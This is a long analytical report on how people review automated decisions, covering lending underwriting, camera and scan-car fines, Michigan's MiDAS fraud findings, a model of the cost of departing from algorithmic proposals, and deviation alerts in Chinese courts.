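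The interviews are better evidence of what staff think their job is than of what they do with a particular score. The thirteen interviewees were volunteers and cannot represent the whole profession, and people do not always know why they decide as they do. In the main experiment, participants' reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

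*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared human and automated decisions on real loans at a large American car lender. The lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. It randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or the automated system. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans.

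| | Automated loans compared with human-underwritten loans |
|---|---|
| Profit | 2.7 percentage points higher (10.2% more than the human average of 26.4%) |
| Default rate | 1.6 percentage points lower (6.8% less than the human average) |
| Annual interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

Higher interest explains part of the extra profit. But it also makes a loan harder to repay, so the lower default rate suggests that the automated system judged risk better.

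In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report that humans and the automated system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the humans' results got much worse while the system's stayed fairly stable. The researchers measured complexity by how hard it was to predict whether the borrower would default.

Incentives seem to explain part of the difference. Car dealers offer each loan to several lenders, which bid for it. This lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value (more than $12,500 on a car worth $10,000). Above that limit, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Just below it, she could win the loan by offering a risky borrower a low rate and still comply with the rules.

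Many human-underwritten loans fell just below the rule's threshold, and those borrowers were more likely to have a past bankruptcy. After 36 months, automated loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than human-underwritten ones. The lender had intended the rule to limit risk, but its staff appear to have used the threshold as a target.

Human discretion therefore cost this lender money. Customers with a human underwriter paid about $66 less interest in the first year on a balance of $15,000, but they defaulted more often, and someone who defaults on a car loan can lose the car. The study doesn't show whether people who were refused a loan would have repaid, so we can't tell from it which method was fairer to them.

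The comparison has other limits. The company randomised the applications, but the results cover only the loans it won, and the two methods may have won different kinds of customer by offering different interest rates. The lender also limited the human underwriters' discretion by giving them guidelines on how to value factors such as credit score and income, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix. Some of the underwriters' poor results may have come from those guidelines.

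Most importantly for human review, the experiment compared people with an automated system that replaced them, and did not test people who could accept or change the system's decision. On that question, Jansen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Costello and colleagues, which found that human discretion improved somewhat on machine recommendations.

### When automated lending does worse

An automated system learns from past borrowers, so it can fail when conditions change suddenly. In research scheduled for finance conferences in 2025 and 2026, Khoei found that automated car-loan underwriting got substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect was strongest among higher-risk borrowers, who were more likely to have their jobs and incomes disrupted by the pandemic. A model might have rated a waiter with a steady payment record as low-risk just before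 his restaurant closed, while an underwriter could have asked about his job.

The human underwriters in the 2013 experiment did worst with these same kinds of borrower. The two findings are compatible, because people may be worse than a model at weighing familiar facts but better at noticing that the facts have changed. But Khoei did not assign applications at random, so other differences between lenders or their customers could explain part of the result. If the finding holds, human underwriters help the lender in unusual conditions, which could justify keeping some of them even if they cost money in normal years.

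Khoei also notes that lenders differ considerably in how much they automate, despite the apparent advantages. Some still rely mainly on people.

Older evidence also favours loan officers. According to an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), the judgement of a group of loan officers helped their lender despite their biases, even though the lender had an automated model with more than 700 pieces of information about each borrower. The finding is more than a decade old, so it cannot show how the same officers would compare with a current model.

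### Mortgage lenders that refuse approved applicants

Most American mortgages go through programmes run by government-backed institutions, which use automated underwriting systems to recommend approval or refusal. These systems cannot use race or ethnicity. Lenders can apply stricter standards, known as overlays, and refuse someone the system would approve. One reason is that lenders sometimes fear bearing the loss themselves, even on a government-guaranteed loan.

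An overlay is a rule that a lender's staff apply to every applicant, such as a requirement to have three months' payments in savings. Like an employee's decision to make an exception, an overlay can make the final decision differ from the algorithm's proposal, but the employee who applies it may have had no discretion.

Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data to examine whether lenders depart from automated recommendations in racially biased ways. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Most of the difference came from recorded risk factors such as credit scores and debt. Among applicants with similar recorded risks and the same automated recommendation, the refusal rate was about 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, and about 1 point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants.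 An influential 1996 study by Munnell and colleagues had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

The remaining gap could reflect discrimination or risks missing from the data, such as low savings. To tell which, Bhutta and colleagues measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with similar recorded risks. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest racial gaps, while the most lenient had almost none. Loans from strict lenders also performed better than the recorded risks would predict, which suggests that those lenders were responding to real risks missing from the data.

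This makes discrimination less likely to explain the whole gap, but does not rule it out. A lender that refuses more borderline applicants also has more opportunities to treat them unequally. In the published version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo say only that unobserved risks explain at least part of the gap.

*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that lenders who dealt with customers in person refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimated that discrimination kept between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applicants from getting a loan from 2009 to 2015. Bhutta and colleagues object that a later version of this research did not account for credit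 scores and other key factors. They also found no clear evidence that the gap was smaller at online lenders, where applicants never meet anyone.

Stricter standards probably helped mortgage lenders by reducing bad loans, but not the applicants who were denied a loan that the automated system would have approved, except perhaps those who would have defaulted. Bhutta and colleagues add that these overlays may affect minority applicants more often even when lenders apply them equally, and that they may not be fully justified when the government carries most of the risk.

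### Changing the inputs

An employee who cannot change a score may be able to change the information behind it. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and an applicant scores 57. The employee reduces the applicant's stated living costs from €900 a month to €700 and runs the calculation again. The new score is 61, and the employee accepts the system's recommendation to approve. The lender's records show no override, although the employee has reversed the original recommendation.

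Jansen and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Berg, Puri and Rocholl that loan officers have incentives to manipulate hard information, the recorded facts used in scoring, to get applications approved. A strict limit on open overrides could strengthen that incentive, because changing an input achieves the same result without using up the employee's override allowance or requiring an explanation.

Even a few such changes can make override statistics misleading. If 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off, and staff openly approve 20 and change the inputs for another 60, the lender will count 20 overrides among the 940 applicants who still appear below it, or about 2%. The true figure is 8%. The false information also stays in the lender's data and could distort the next version of the score.

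Some changes are honest corrections, for example when the employee typed an income of €1,900 but the payslip showed €2,900. A lender can tell corrections from manipulation only if it keeps each version of the application and the supporting documents. It could also check whether changes repeatedly end with a score just above the cut-off, but this alone would not prove manipulation, because careful staff may recheck the figures mainly when an applicant has narrowly failed. If applicants with changed inputs default more often than others with the same final score, the changes are more likely to have concealed real risk.

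An honest correction helps both the lender and the applicant. When the changes conceal risk, the lender makes loans it meant to refuse, and applicants may be unable to repay them.

Staff could also alter inputs to justify a refusal. Bhutta and colleagues used survey data to test whether mortgage lenders understated minority applicants' incomes, which would have made those applicants look riskier. They found no clear evidence that lenders did this more often for minority applicants than for white applicants.

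## What happens when officials check automated fines

An official who checks a camera fine usually has only a photograph, or a mismatch between two databases, and nobody to ask for more information, whereas a lender's employee who doubts a credit score can ask the applicant for another payslip. The fines are also small compared with a car loan, and so many cases arrive that the official may spend only seconds on each.

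Most of the evidence about how officials check automated fines comes from audits and from mistakes that reached the news. It shows how review fails but not how often, because correct decisions get little attention.

### How long a reviewer has

New York City's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras issue more than 40,000 violations a day, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. The city's transportation department says that a person reviews every one. It declined to say how many people do this, so outsiders cannot calculate how long each case gets. They can calculate how many reviewers the city would need:

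reviewers = cases per day × seconds per case ÷ (3,600 × hours of checking per person per day).

If each reviewer spent seven hours a day checking, the city would need about 95 reviewers to give every case a minute, or eight to give every case five seconds. It would need somewhat more if the 40,000 leaves out cases that reviewers reject.

Dutch municipalities use cars with cameras to check whether people have paid for parking. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cites a report by the broadcaster AT5 that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute, although their employers set no time limit. At 30 images a minute, a reviewer spends two seconds on each, though a case may take a little longer because it can include several images.

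An official may be able to see in a few seconds that a driver has a phone at his ear, but probably needs longer to find a disabled parking permit behind a reflection on the windscreen, or to work out whether a sign allows parking on that day of the week.

Small fines do not rule out longer checks. Most of the Dutch municipalities charge the legal maximum of €78.80 on top of the unpaid parking tax. If a reviewer cost €40 an hour (an invented figure), a five-minute check would cost about €3.30, or 4% of that charge. The cost per fine would be higher, because reviewers also check cases that don't lead to a fine, but the system should still be affordable.

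### Mistaken fines from phone and bus cameras

Dutch authorities fined 248,020 people for using a phone while driving or cycling in 2025, and about 73,000 of those fines came from new cameras that detect distracted drivers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) describes the best-known Dutch mistake, in which Tim Hansenn, who works with artificial intelligence, received a €380 fine after a police camera photographed him scratching his head.

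Hansenn looked up the photograph. At first glance he seems to be on the phone, but a closer look shows that his hand is empty, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A reviewer with only two seconds could easily make the same mistake as the software. It is unclear whether an officer looked at the photograph before the fine was sent, so the case is better evidence that a photograph can mislead than of how a reviewer behaved.

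Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell from some photographs whether a driver is holding a phone. PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver* describes a Dutch woman who held an ice pack to her cheek as she drove home after having a wisdom tooth removed. A camera recorded the ice pack as a phone, and her boyfriend, who owned the car, was fined €439. Officers in a police car she passed could have stopped her and asked to see what she was holding, but they did not.

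In 2024, cameras mounted on New York buses wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes on two routes, although the photographs were often clear. More than 870 of these vehicles were ticketed in legal parking spaces that interrupt the bus lane, because nobody had programmed the system to recognise the spaces. Johnatan Cuji's ticket included a photograph of his car in a legal space. George Han received about ten tickets, three of them on the same day.

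The remaining roughly 3,000 tickets went out during a 60-day warning period when drivers were not supposed to pay anything, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). Hayden AI, the company behind the cameras, told OPB that the problem was a configuration error and had "nothing to do with the AI or the technology".

That defence is plausible, but it makes the human review look worse. If the software correctly found a parked vehicle and read its number plate, a reviewer who checked only those two things would have confirmed every wrong ticket. She also had to know where parking was legal to catch Cuji's. The MTA, which runs the buses, says that city employees receive the location and time of each violation along with the video and images, so a reviewer could have caught the early tickets with just a list of the dates when fines were due to start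 on each route.

The mistakes were also repeated, so a single reviewer who noticed the problem and could report it, rather than only cancel the case on her screen, might have prevented thousands of tickets. The city declined to explain how its reviewers had missed the errors. The MTA cancelled the tickets and refunded the drivers who had paid.

Rutgers' *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* describes a similar case in Alameda, California, where a bus agency issued $110 tickets to some cars parked legally away from a bus stop. It reports that both this agency and New York's said that staff reviewed the cases.

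The New York figures can't be used to calculate an error rate. The 3,800 known mistakes are 0.7% of the more than 530,000 violations the bus cameras had issued since 2019, but they were all found on two routes. The other routes may have had few mistakes, or many that nobody found.

### Dutch parking scan cars

A Dutch scan car can check about 1,200 parked cars an hour, according to one supplier. It photographs each car, and software reads the number plate and looks it up in a national register of parking rights. If the driver has paid or has a permit, the system deletes the data. Otherwise, it sends the photographs to a reviewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that at least 40 municipalities make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Legally, these are demands for unpaid tax plus enforcement costs, but drivers experience them as fines.

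The authority received details of the human check from nine municipalities:

- In four, reviewers in an office decide every case from the photographs.
- Three work in the same way but send an officer to the street if the reviewer is unsure.
- Two always send an officer to look at the car.

The office reviewer sees the photographs and the plate number that the software read from them. Her screen often also shows the make and colour of the car registered under that number, so she can spot a misread plate if, for example, the photographs show a red Volkswagen but the number belongs to a blue Ford. She then decides whether to issue the fine.

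An officer on foot can walk around the car, look for a permit on the dashboard, and notice someone carrying boxes from the boot into a shop. The scan car takes still pictures as it passes, and these may show none of this. Disabled drivers are especially likely to be fined wrongly, because their permit belongs to a person and is not normally linked to a number plate in the register. The software therefore flags the car as unpaid, and the fine goes out unless the reviewer spots the paper permit behind the windscreen.

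Sending an officer in doubtful cases solves the problem only if the reviewer has doubts. A photograph of a parked car with nobody near it looks complete, even if the driver is inside a shop making a delivery. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that automation bias may stop reviewers from noticing that they have too little information. Under the stricter definition from Jovchevski and colleagues, missing a visible permit could be automation bias, but failing to see a driver who is outside the picture could not. Better training might help reviewers notice the permit, but they can't find the driver by studying the photograph more closely.

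Even an officer on the street cannot catch every error. One resident told the municipality about a new number plate, but it did not record the change properly. The resident received nine wrongful fines in a short time, and then a wheel clamp. The photographs were presumably accurate, and the register showed no permit for that plate, so a reviewer could have discovered the mistake only by noticing how many fines there were and asking the resident or a colleague.

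The authority estimates that more than 10% of scan-car fines are wrong, even though a person always checks the case first. The City of Rotterdam also tells drivers that a person always takes part in the assessment. In written questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked whether such a high error rate made a human check necessary before a fine is issued. A rule requiring that check would change little unless it also specified what the person must be able to see.

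The study does not show that scan cars are less accurate than officers on foot were. According to its conclusion, the share of wrongful fines has risen sharply because of the cars, but according to an earlier chapter, the municipalities' data are too incomplete for that comparison. The number of wrongful fines could have grown simply because the cars check so many more vehicles. Nine municipalities are also too few to establish whether those that always send an officer make fewer mistakes.

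### Three human checks in Queensland

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras have more layers of review than the Dutch scan cars, because company staff check the images before two state officials do. The figures for 2024 from the Queensland Audit Office show how many cases each stage removed (the last column is a calculation from them):

| Stage | Cases examined | Cases removed | Cases examined for every 100 fines |
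|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 205.7 million | about 183,000 |
| Company staff | 2.7 million | 2.56 million | about 2,370 |
| State officials | 137,000 | 23,000 | about 120 |

People therefore remove many of the software's flags, which is some evidence that they do not simply approve them. But company staff and officials do different work. Company staff see about 19 images to reject for every one to pass on, while officials see five cases that end in a fine for every one that does not. Officials might come to expect an offence in every photograph, and approving them all without looking would give the same result as careful review about 83% of the time.

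Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1,000 drivers, and each of three reviewers misses 10% of the errors that reach her. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one wrongful fine remains (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 50 photographs look so much like phone use that everybody misreads them, at least 50 wrongful fines remain, and a fourth reviewer would not catch those 50. Hansenn's photograph may have been of this kind.

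The transport department audits the system every week to check that the software's results agree with the human assessments and meet accuracy standards. This should reveal when the software gets worse, but an audit that relies on agreement cannot find photographs that both the software and the reviewers misread. The revenue office also reports problems to the department, which passes them on to the company, so an official who notices a repeated mistake has a way to get it corrected.

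The Queensland Audit Office approved of these measures but found that the department still had to assess whether its safeguards, including human review, were complete and effective. It also listed inadequate human involvement among the system's ethical risks. The 114,000 fines in its figures include some that the state later withdrew.

### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

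The only large official comparison between cases a computer decided alone and cases a person handled comes from unemployment benefits in Michigan. The stakes were higher than in a parking case because the state accused people of fraud, added penalties and demanded money back.

From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared employers' and claimants' records and flagged possible fraud. It sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which people who no longer claimed benefits might have had no reason to open. They had 10 days to reply, after which they received a letter notifying them that the state had charged them with fraud. If they did not appeal within 30 days, the state began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases had gone through this process without any human review, according to Undark's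 *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency had made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
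| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts, including a University of Michigan explainer (2024), give a higher error rate of 93%. That number comes from an earlier partial review, which covered fewer cases than the final one. It found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

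The state did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the investigators may not have caused all of the large difference that the table suggests they made. The state may have sent them the cases with stronger evidence of fraud, and more of those findings would then have survived even if the investigators had done nothing useful. Their cases also involved contact with the claimant as well as staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Talking to the accused person may have prevented more mistakes than having an official examine the file.

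Investigators still left a great many wrong findings in place. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases that staff had handled, helps explain why. In the first 14,454 of these cases, the agency reversed 6,872 findings, and 72% of the reversed findings had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

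Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $460 a week, so she appears to have worked the whole time she was claiming. An investigator who repeats the calculation gets the same answer, and will find the mistake only by asking for weekly pay records. Averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so the investigators may have been following their instructions.

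Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. A phone call or a second look at the file was enough to correct these mistakes.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had owed nothing. In most of the final review's reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages when employers failed to supply weekly figures, and some of those claimants may have worked while claiming. The 85% and 44% therefore measure how often the state could not support a fraud finding, which is a serious failure, but not how often people owed nothing.

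In August 2015, Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone and assigned them to trained staff. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, and a later settlement provided another $20 million for the people affected.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Authorities often know how many people contest a decision and how many of them win, but these figures can reveal little about the decisions nobody contests. In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7% of the total. Nobody had appealed the rest. The state reversed about 44,000 of those findings, or 70%, but only after it reopened the files itself.

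People have even less reason to contest a small fine. Suppose a driver has a 60% chance of getting a €78.80 fine cancelled, so objecting would save her about €47 on average. If finding a receipt and writing the letter would take three hours, and she values her time at €20 an hour, she would spend €60 worth of time. She is better off paying, even if she knows the fine is wrong.

The Dutch procedure discourages objections in other ways. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens collected its data in January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required drivers to pay while their objection was pending, although some have since changed this. Some municipalities allowed only 14 days for payment, compared with eight weeks for an ordinary Dutch traffic fine. None of the notices mentioned a scan car, and only one told drivers they could ask for the photographs, so a driver whose plate the software had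 misread might not realise that a photograph could prove it.

The share of objections that succeed is also a poor guide to which authority makes more mistakes. LINDA.'s *Aanvechten parkeerboete scanauto werkt* reports figures that the Dutch broadcaster NOS obtained from four cities. Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. These could reflect differences in accuracy, but they could equally reflect who objects and how generously each city treats them. The following invented example assumes that both cities decide every objection correctly:

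| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Fines issued | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong fines | 100 | 200 |
| Objections from wrongly fined drivers | 45 | 30 |
| Objections from other drivers | 15 | 45 |
| Objections upheld | 75% | 40% |
| Fines cancelled after an objection | 4.5% | 3% |

City B makes twice as many mistakes but looks better on both measures a city would normally publish. In practice, the people who decide objections may also make mistakes. Six of the nine Dutch municipalities had outsourced both the parking checks and the handling of objections.

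If cities cancel only wrong fines, the share of fines they cancel is a minimum for the error rate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used this method to estimate that more than 10% of fines were wrong. In the nine municipalities, 1,000 scans led on average to 11 fines, two objections and one cancellation, so about one fine in 11 was wrong even if every driver who didn't object deserved the fine. If one more driver per 1,000 scans paid a wrongful fine without objecting, two of the 11 would be wrong, or about 18%. The authority gives 15% for this scenario, apparently because it applies the assumption to national estimates and rounds differently. The minimum is slightly uncertain because some municipalities also counted fines they had cancelled for reasons other than error.

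The same scenario explains why a city may believe that its system hardly ever fails. Only two of the 1,000 scanned cars receive a wrongful fine, which sounds like 99.8% accuracy. But nearly all the other cars had paid and were never going to receive a fine. Among the drivers who do get one, the risk that it is wrong is far higher. The authority therefore recommends that municipalities track the false discovery rate:

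false discovery rate = wrong fines ÷ (wrong fines + right fines).

To measure how many wrongful fines it sends out, a municipality has to investigate a sample of the fines that nobody contested. The photographs would show a missed permit or a misread plate, but only the drivers could say that they had been unloading. Planted test cases could measure only how many errors reviewers catch. Only one of the municipalities that answered the authority's questions reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars.

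## What it costs to depart from a proposal

An official who reviews traffic fines proposed by software may notice that one is probably wrong and issue it anyway. Approving it takes one click and no explanation, while cancelling it could mean filling in a form, explaining herself to a manager, and taking the blame if the driver turns out to be guilty. A sharper photograph would not change her decision much, because she already doubts the software. She is deterred by the burden of justification, which is the extra work, explanation or exposure to blame that falls on a reviewer who departs from a proposal but not on one who follows it.

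### A simple model of the reviewer's costs

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess model mathematically how a proposal can change what a reviewer stands to lose as well as what she believes. A judge who learns that a tool recommends detention may raise her estimate of the danger, which is sensible if the tool is any good. She may also expect more trouble for herself if she releases the defendant against the tool's advice and he commits a crime. The information helps her decide well, but fear of that trouble can lead her to a worse decision.

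In a simplified example with invented numbers, a wrong decision causes the reviewer a loss of 10, perhaps in conscience or reputation. Let q be the probability she assigns to the proposal being wrong, given everything she knows, including the proposal itself. Her expected loss is 10q if she follows the proposal and 10(1 − q) if she departs from it, so she departs whenever she thinks the proposal is more likely wrong than right.

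Now add 10 in blame for a mistaken departure, and 2 in paperwork for every departure, mistaken or not. She departs only if

10q > 20(1 − q) + 2,

which means that q must exceed 22/30, or about 73%. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the proposal is wrong will follow it, although she expects to be making a mistake.

Blame alone would raise the threshold to about 67%, and paperwork alone to 60%. If c is the cost of a wrong decision, b the extra blame and k the paperwork, she departs only if

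q > (c + b + k) ÷ (2c + b).

The main model in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper includes blame for mistaken departures from a proposal, but not the paperwork that departing can require. Blame cannot deter someone who is certain that the proposal is wrong, because she expects no mistake. Paperwork can deter even her if she minds filling in the form as much as making a wrong decision, because she then gains nothing by departing.

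This could easily happen with small fines. An official who checks parking cases may lose almost nothing when a stranger wrongly pays €78.80. If her loss from that mistake is 1 and her loss from filling in the form is 2, she will never cancel a fine, however clear the photograph is. The driver's loss does not affect her decision unless she cares about it or her employer makes her answer for it.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra blame. One is institutional, since a bad outcome may trigger an audit or a complaint, and a doctor or hiring manager who ignored a recommendation will find the decision harder to defend. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A reviewer may compare her result with what would have happened if she had followed the proposal. If losses hurt her twice as much as gains please her, a mistaken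 departure feels like losing 20 and a successful one like gaining 10. She then needs to be 67% sure before departing, the same as when a mistake brings 10 in blame, even if nobody else finds out about it.

Reviewers who defer for these reasons look just like reviewers with automation bias. The model shows that deference can be a reasonable response to a badly designed job. It does not measure how many reviewers defer for these reasons or how much blame they expect.

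### How blame wastes what the reviewer knows

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if mistaken departures have worse consequences for the reviewer, she follows proposals at least as often as before, and her decisions never get better for the authority and usually get worse. They explain that a reviewer often has information the tool lacks, and this information affects the final decision only when she is willing to act on it.

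They illustrate this with an artificial example. A judge and a tool have separate pieces of evidence about a defendant, each measured from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will miss court if the two values add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention when its own value is above 0.5. The judge sees her own value and the recommendation, but not the tool's value.

The following figures are calculated from that example, on the assumption that detaining someone harmless is as bad as releasing someone who misses court, and that any extra blame for mistakenly departing from the proposal applies whether the departure is to detain or to release.

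| | Proposals the judge changes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the tool | – | 25% |
| Tool without the judge | – | 25% |
| Judge with the tool, no extra blame | 25% | 12.5% |
| Judge with the tool, extra blame equal to the cost of a mistake | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| Judge who never departs | 0% | 25% |

The judge releases a defendant against the tool's advice if her own value is 0.25 or lower. Extra blame for departing from the advice lowers that threshold to about 0.17. The judge and the tool together make half as many mistakes as either would alone, but if the blame is heavy enough to stop her from ever departing, none of her knowledge affects the court's decisions.

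A proposal can lead to worse decisions than no proposal. If a judge would be right in 80% of cases on her own but is too afraid to contradict a tool that is right in 70%, she will be right in only 70%.

According to McLaughlin and Spiess, blame distorts decisions most when the evidence is weak. A reviewer who can plainly see a wallet in a driver's hand has little to fear from departing from the proposal, but a judge forecasting crime can rarely be sure. If the evidence leaves her nearly undecided, fear of blame may determine her decision. Sentencing tools are often only moderately accurate, so many judges who use them will be in this position.

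Judges may also be blamed only for mistaken releases, because mistaken detentions hardly ever become public. Similarly, McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees the work that person would have done. Having to justify departures may therefore discourage lenient ones much more than harsh ones, even if the rules for both are the same.

### Searching for similar cases in China

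Chinese courts have deliberately made it harder for judges to depart from a proposal, so that people who commit similar acts receive similar judgments wherever they are tried. Earlier judgments are not generally binding in China, so the courts have had to find other ways to make judges consider them.

One way is a compulsory search. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court on judicial accountability required judges to look for similar and related cases before making a judgment, according to the China Justice Observer, which adds that the court hoped to achieve consistency through artificial intelligence. Guidance that took effect on 31 July 2020 described the duty more narrowly. As summarised in the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), it required a search in four situations:

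- someone has proposed sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the adjudication committee, a body of senior judges within the court
- the legal principles are unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one
- the court's president or a division head requires a search
- other relevant circumstances apply.

The judge in charge does the search and is responsible for its accuracy. She starts with Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects as models, and works down through other model cases and provincial judgments to those of her own court and the court directly above it. Once she finds a similar case at one level, she can stop. She should refer to a Guiding Case unless it conflicts with newer law, and she may consider the others.

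The Supreme People's Court has since widened the duty. Under the working procedures for its database of reference cases, described by the National Law Review, courts at all levels are to search the database when they hear a case. The Supreme People's Court also said that judges must rule in line with similar cases in the database.

Searching earlier cases may take a judge an hour, but it takes the same time whether or not she then follows them. In the model above, the search would not change her threshold for departing, though it could make her better informed. The burden of justification arises at the next step, when software compares her draft with other judges' decisions.

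### Alerts when a draft judgment deviates

The high court of Jiangsu province has a platform that takes information from the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the judge's. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025).

Suppose the platform predicts 20 months and warns about any sentence more than 20% away from its prediction. A judge can then give anything from 16 to 24 months without a warning. If she thinks 26 months is right, she can impose it and deal with the consequences of a warning, or give 24 and avoid them. If she gives 24, the court's records would show no warning, even though the platform has shortened the sentence by two months.

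The car lender's underwriters treated their loan limit similarly, placing many risky loans just below it. A court could look for the same behaviour by checking whether an unusual number of sentences fall just inside the warning threshold.

A warning means only that a sentence is unusual. The sentence could still be right if the defendant has circumstances that hardly any earlier defendant shared. A judge who follows a wrong prediction gets no warning. If judges make their sentences less unusual to avoid warnings, a system later trained on those sentences will make judges seem to agree more than they did.

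The burden a warning places on a judge depends on what she has to do about it. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that the software can compare a draft judgment with earlier cases and issue an inconsistency warning, which would require the judge to explain the difference. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and official documents, Luo writes that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms automatically propose "corrections". Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar.

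*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that, under reforms that began in 2015, court leaders can no longer approve or rewrite judgments in cases they did not hear. But they can ask a judge to report on a case if her decision may conflict with an earlier decision by her own court or a higher court. If they disagree with her, they must take the case to a meeting of judges or to the adjudication committee. Any resulting advice does not bind her, and it goes into the case file. Under guidance from 2021, leaders can also read the file, attend the hearing and ask her to reconsider.

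The judge is formally free to hear all the objections and keep her decision, but the people asking her to reconsider have considerable influence over her career. Departing from the proposal is hard because she has to explain herself to them, even if the explanation might take only ten minutes.

Papagianneas describes a case-management platform in Jiangxi province that makes disagreement easy to see. Its software picks out sensitive cases and sends them to court leaders. It also records what judges and leaders do, and a higher court can use these records to evaluate them. When a higher court overturns a judgment or sends a case back, the platform notifies the original judge and prompts her to reply, either agreeing or objecting.

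The Jiangxi court's report admitted that judges were reluctant to use their right to object, and that the higher judges were unhappy when they did. These judges were disagreeing with senior colleagues, not with software, but the admission is still telling because the court had every reason to praise the platform.

There is little evidence of how alerts affect sentences. Luo gives no figures on how many alerts judges receive or how often they change a draft afterwards. Papagianneas relies largely on official reports, which describe how courts want their systems to work, and he notes that these reports do not show how judges use the systems. Some local courts in Jiangxi hardly used the platform.

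The reforms also made judges responsible for life for the quality of their cases. According to research cited by Papagianneas, this made them more willing to resist interference from their leaders. In terms of the model, lifelong responsibility gives judges more to lose by following a bad instruction, which may partly offset what they would lose by refusing.

### Whether judges must explain every rejection

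Some press reports in 2022 claimed that Chinese judges had to give written reasons whenever they rejected the system's recommendation. Chen reported that year in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that, according to the Supreme People's Court, artificial intelligence had a role in every verdict. If both claims were true, any judge in China who disagreed with the software would have to explain why in writing.

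The Supreme People's Court's national documents do not support this. The most relevant, *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in December 2022, says that artificial intelligence may never decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes, and that its results are for reference only. Users may decide whether to accept its help and may stop using it at any time. The Opinions do not require anyone who rejects a recommendation to give reasons.

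The 2020 guidance on similar cases requires written reasons when a party or prosecutor cites a Guiding Case. The judgment must then state whether the court referred to that case and why, as the Library of Congress explains. If they cite any other case, the court can respond less formally. In both situations, the court must respond because someone made an argument in court, whether or not software was involved.

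The press claim may exaggerate a real requirement. If CGTN and Luo are right, some judges must explain themselves when a draft differs from earlier cases. That is narrower than a duty to explain every rejected recommendation, and the explanation may go to a superior rather than into the judgment. A local court could also have a stricter rule that doesn't appear in national documents.

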